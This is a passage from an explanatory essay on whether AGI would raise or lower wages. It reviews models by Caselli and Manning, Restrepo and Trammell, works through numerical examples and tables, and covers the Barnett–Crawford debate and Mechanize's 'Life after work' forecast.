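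They still differ about what such measures would achieve. Korinek and Stiglitz want to secure people's incomes and living space even if their labor is worth very little. Smith thinks a limit on data centers would also protect jobs. This is doubtful if the limit applies to energy, because chips keep becoming more efficient. If a data center does twice as much work per unit of electricity, the same energy allowance supports twice as much machine labor, and the wage can fall as if the number of data centers had doubled. An energy limit would keep food and heating affordable, but to keep the doctor's fee up, a government would have to limit compute itself and tighten the limit each time AI could do more with the same chips.

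## Do cheaper machines lower the average wage?

Two formal papers give conditions under which wages would hold up without limits on data centers. Both use the same theory of wages as Korinek and Stiglitz, so their different conclusions result from a few assumptions about what production needs.

### Who gains from a better machine

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning (2019) prove that new technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They assume constant returns to scale, competition between firms, and an interest rate that the new technology does not change. They also assume that rich and poor people divide their spending among goods in the same way. They compare economies that have fully adjusted to their technology and leave out the transition.

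To illustrate the proof, suppose 100 workers use 500 machines, and each machine costs as much as one unit of consumer goods. After replacing worn-out machines, they produce 150 units a year. The interest rate is 10 percent, so the machines' owners receive 50 units and the workers receive the other 100, or 1 each.

Then an invention lets the same people and machines produce 180 units. The extra 30 goes to the workers, because if machines earn more than 10 percent, investors build more of them until the return falls back to 10 percent. The original machines therefore still earn 50, and the workers get 130. The last machine investors add earns only what it adds to output, so its owner's income doesn't come out of wages.

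If the invention also changes the price of machines, the owners' 10 percent is worth more or less:

| | Output | Owners receive | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 150 | 50 | 1.00 |
| After, machine price falls to 0.5 | 180 | 25 | 1.55 |
| After, machine price stays at 1 | 180 | 50 | 1.30 |
| After, machine price rises to 2 | 180 | 100 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the average wage falls even though output has risen. Caselli and Manning construct a case like this in the 2017 version of their paper, where an invention makes machines much more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build. They consider it unlikely in practice, because in most data investment goods are getting cheaper relative to consumer goods.

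The average can also hide large losses. Caselli and Manning show that at least one type of worker must gain, but most workers could lose, and some could be unable to find work at any wage. If people could move freely between occupations, all workers would gain, because wages in different occupations would rise together.

Workers do well in this model because labor is the only thing people can't make more of. A fixed resource such as land would break the assumption of constant returns. Caselli and Manning give the example of robots that require a rare earth, whose owners might collect all the gains. They call this "a different argument from most accounts", but Korinek and Stiglitz make the same argument about land.

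AGI causes a second problem, because robots that can do everything people do make labor reproducible too. Caselli and Manning find that wages and all prices would then fall to zero. They call this "total abundance" and acknowledge that their method is not well suited to analyzing it. So their theorem is good news about most machines, but it doesn't settle what happens to wages after AGI.

The assumption about interest rates may not hold either. In most standard models, interest rates are higher when the economy grows faster, and output grows by 18 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's fast scenario. In the example above, an interest rate of 20 percent would cut the average wage to 0.80, as doubling the machine price does.

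### Restrepo's model of AGI

Pascual Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, starts from AGI in *We Won't be Missed*. For each kind of work, he writes

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is human labor, Q is compute, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labor. If α is 10, then 50 units of compute do the work of five people. This is Korinek and Stiglitz's H + M applied to one task at a time.

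Restrepo assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound, and that α eventually becomes finite for every task. He includes therapy and nursing, arguing that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who discussed the paper for NBER, doubt this holds for sports, where people pay to watch humans struggle.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of it, or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics.

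He finds that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that AI should specialize and leave the rest to people. If people did all of one bottleneck task, the amount of it done would stay fixed while everything else kept growing with compute, and the task would hold back the whole economy. Moving some compute into it would then be worthwhile.

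Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialize. Suppose Greta's farm were a hundred times larger. Carlos's 1,000 apples would be far too few for her, so she would grow apples as well as wheat. The price would then settle at her opportunity cost, 25 apples per ton of wheat, and Carlos, the smaller partner, would get all the gains from trade. He could sell his apples for 40 tons of wheat, when he could grow only 20 himself.

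### A wage tied to compute

In Restrepo's model, AI contributes more to production than people do. People earn the value of the compute their work saves, which is the amount of compute needed to replace them multiplied by the value of each unit. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than this. If they earned more, automating their work would be profitable.

A wage tied to machines doesn't have to fall as the machines improve. Suppose there is only one kind of work, and an hour of it is worth $30. If AI needs 10 units of compute to do an hour's work, each unit is worth $3. A person who works for an hour saves 10 units, so the wage is $30. If better software cuts the requirement to 1 unit, that unit is worth $30, and the wage is still $30.

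Smith's doctor lost income when compute became cheap because each additional gigaflop earned less in engineering. In the one-task economy, additional compute does more of the same work, and each hour of that work is still worth $30. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Philip Trammell uses this reasoning to answer the question of why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He replies that if a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, power plant owners can charge a lot for it.

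When there are many tasks and compute is the main constraint, the value of compute falls at first because it goes to its most valuable uses before spreading to less valuable ones. Once AI does some of every bottleneck task, twice as much compute can do twice as much of each. With constant returns, each additional unit then adds as much as the one before, so the value of compute stops falling at some level above zero. Smith argued that the value of compute would rise without limit. Restrepo finds the opposite, but total wages still rise during this transition because more compute in some tasks makes labor in other tasks more valuable.

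The transition is rougher if compute is plentiful but the software to automate work is still missing. Firms then automate each task as soon as the software can do it. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears once AI can do all their tasks.

Restrepo describes one way compute could keep gaining value. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology makes each unit of compute produce more. By the same formula, wages would rise along with the value of compute.

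Labor's share of income goes to zero regardless. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all computers together could one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains together perform at most about 10^28, a tiny fraction of that.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before. With constant returns, they would produce as much per person as everyone did before AGI. If the average wage was $30 an hour before AGI and $20 after, each hour of work moved to the zone would add $30 of output there and remove $20 from the AGI economy, raising total output by $10. But competitive markets already maximize output, so no such gain is possible. The average wage in the AGI economy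 must therefore be at least $30.

The proof requires only that people could build the zone, not that anyone does. Like Caselli and Manning's result, it rules out a fall in the average wage, but some workers' wages could still fall.

Restrepo also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, while workers today already use a great deal of it. Thompson and colleagues therefore question whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers. Restrepo's proof would not rule out a fall like the one in Korinek and Suh's calculation with fixed capital, where wages dropped from their peak to their pre-automation level and workers lost most of their pay.

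Restrepo admits that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. In the earlier example with 400 units of land, 25 people earned a wage of 2 each before the machines. If five of them now set up a zone with their old share of the land, 80 units, they would produce 20, as before. But the machines have raised the rent on a unit of land from 0.125 to 0.5, so the zone would owe 40 in rent, twice what it produces. The five would keep the most by renting only 5 units of land. They would then produce 5, pay 2.5 in rent and keep 0.5 each, the same as the wage in the AGI economy.

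One of Restrepo's two answers is that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. This is plausible for energy, but he doesn't model it, and in the land example the wage recovered only when land increased sixteenfold. Thompson and colleagues call constant returns to labor and compute alone a strong assumption. They write that Restrepo's results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor.

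Restrepo also argues that wages and rents together would rise even if these resources stayed fixed. A zone that brought its own land could produce as much as before, so the total income from land and labor cannot fall. In the example, it rises from 100 to 212.5. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", which is true of humanity as a whole but not of tenants, who own no land.

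### Tools as a scarce resource

The zone would need tools as well as land, but Restrepo's model has no capital apart from compute. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin point out that investors might stop building equipment for people because equipment for AI pays better. *Wages under superintelligence* considers the extreme case, in which people can't afford any capital and earn only what they can produce with their bare hands.

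Suppose the 100 workers with 500 machines produce 150 units, as they did before the invention, but investors can now earn 30 percent on data centers. Machines for human workers would have to earn 30 percent too, which on 500 machines is 150 units, or everything the workers produce. That would leave nothing for wages, so the workers would end up with fewer machines and lower pay. People can always build more machines, so this could happen without any shortage of land.

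Trammell sets out how the effect of full automation depends on returns to scale and on how closely AI substitutes for people. If there is only one kind of capital, he gets these results for wages:

| If all inputs double, output ... | AI still complements people a little | AI and people are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | could rise or fall | fall |
| doubles | rise | could rise or fall |
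| more than doubles | rise | rise |

With several kinds of capital, wages can fall toward zero even in cases where the table shows them rising. This can happen if technology improves automated production much faster than it improves the tools people use. If both improve at the same rate, wages rise.

Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation today because a fairly small share of income goes to natural resources. He adds that this holds only if the economy stays fairly close to its present state. An economy with billions of AI workers would be far from that state.

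### Barnett's forecast and Crawford's reply

Forecasts also differ. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) guessed that the chance of this was 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. Benzell and Fradkin reject Restrepo's argument that people could always break away from the AI economy, but their estimates of the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI are still 70 and 80 percent.

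Barnett's argument is close to Korinek and Stiglitz's. He thinks that in the short run AI workers could multiply much faster than railroads, factories and other infrastructure, which would lower the value of each worker. Faster innovation might offset this for many years. He expects innovation to reach physical limits in the long run while land and energy remain scarce, so that wages fall toward the cost of an AI's energy.

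To show that innovation must end, Barnett calculates that growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is convincing over 30,000 years but provides little evidence about the next 100. His forecast for this century must depend on bottlenecks that arrive much sooner, and he does not estimate when they will.

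Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, objected to the whole argument. He asked who would buy an economy's output if people earned almost nothing. He argued that AI is a kind of capital, and that adding capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. He expected people to move up into managing AI systems and later into owning the businesses that use them. He also thought it absurd to worry about wages once technology reached its limits, since by then people would have everything they needed.

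AI could lower wages even if it counts as capital, since the machine in the widget example was also capital and it cut wages. Crawford's managers are safe only until AI can do their jobs. Low wages need not leave an economy without customers, because the owners of AI could buy its output themselves.

Crawford's argument is stronger when he separates wages from welfare. He complained that Barnett mentioned the difference only at the end, though the current version of the article also notes it near the beginning. Barnett expects people to live comfortably on investments, government payments and charity, while Crawford expects them to live mostly on what they own. Both agree that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. They disagree mainly about how soon wages might fall and whether that would matter.

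In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will cause wages to collapse but make most people much richer. Their company, Mechanize, aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

Their model for this future is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on generous pensions. Cowen cited Qatar as a reason for doubt because it is not a democracy. Barnett and colleagues reply that democracies already redistribute a great deal and have spent a growing share of their income on welfare as they got richer. They concede that people who own almost nothing could starve, but consider this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income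 democracies".
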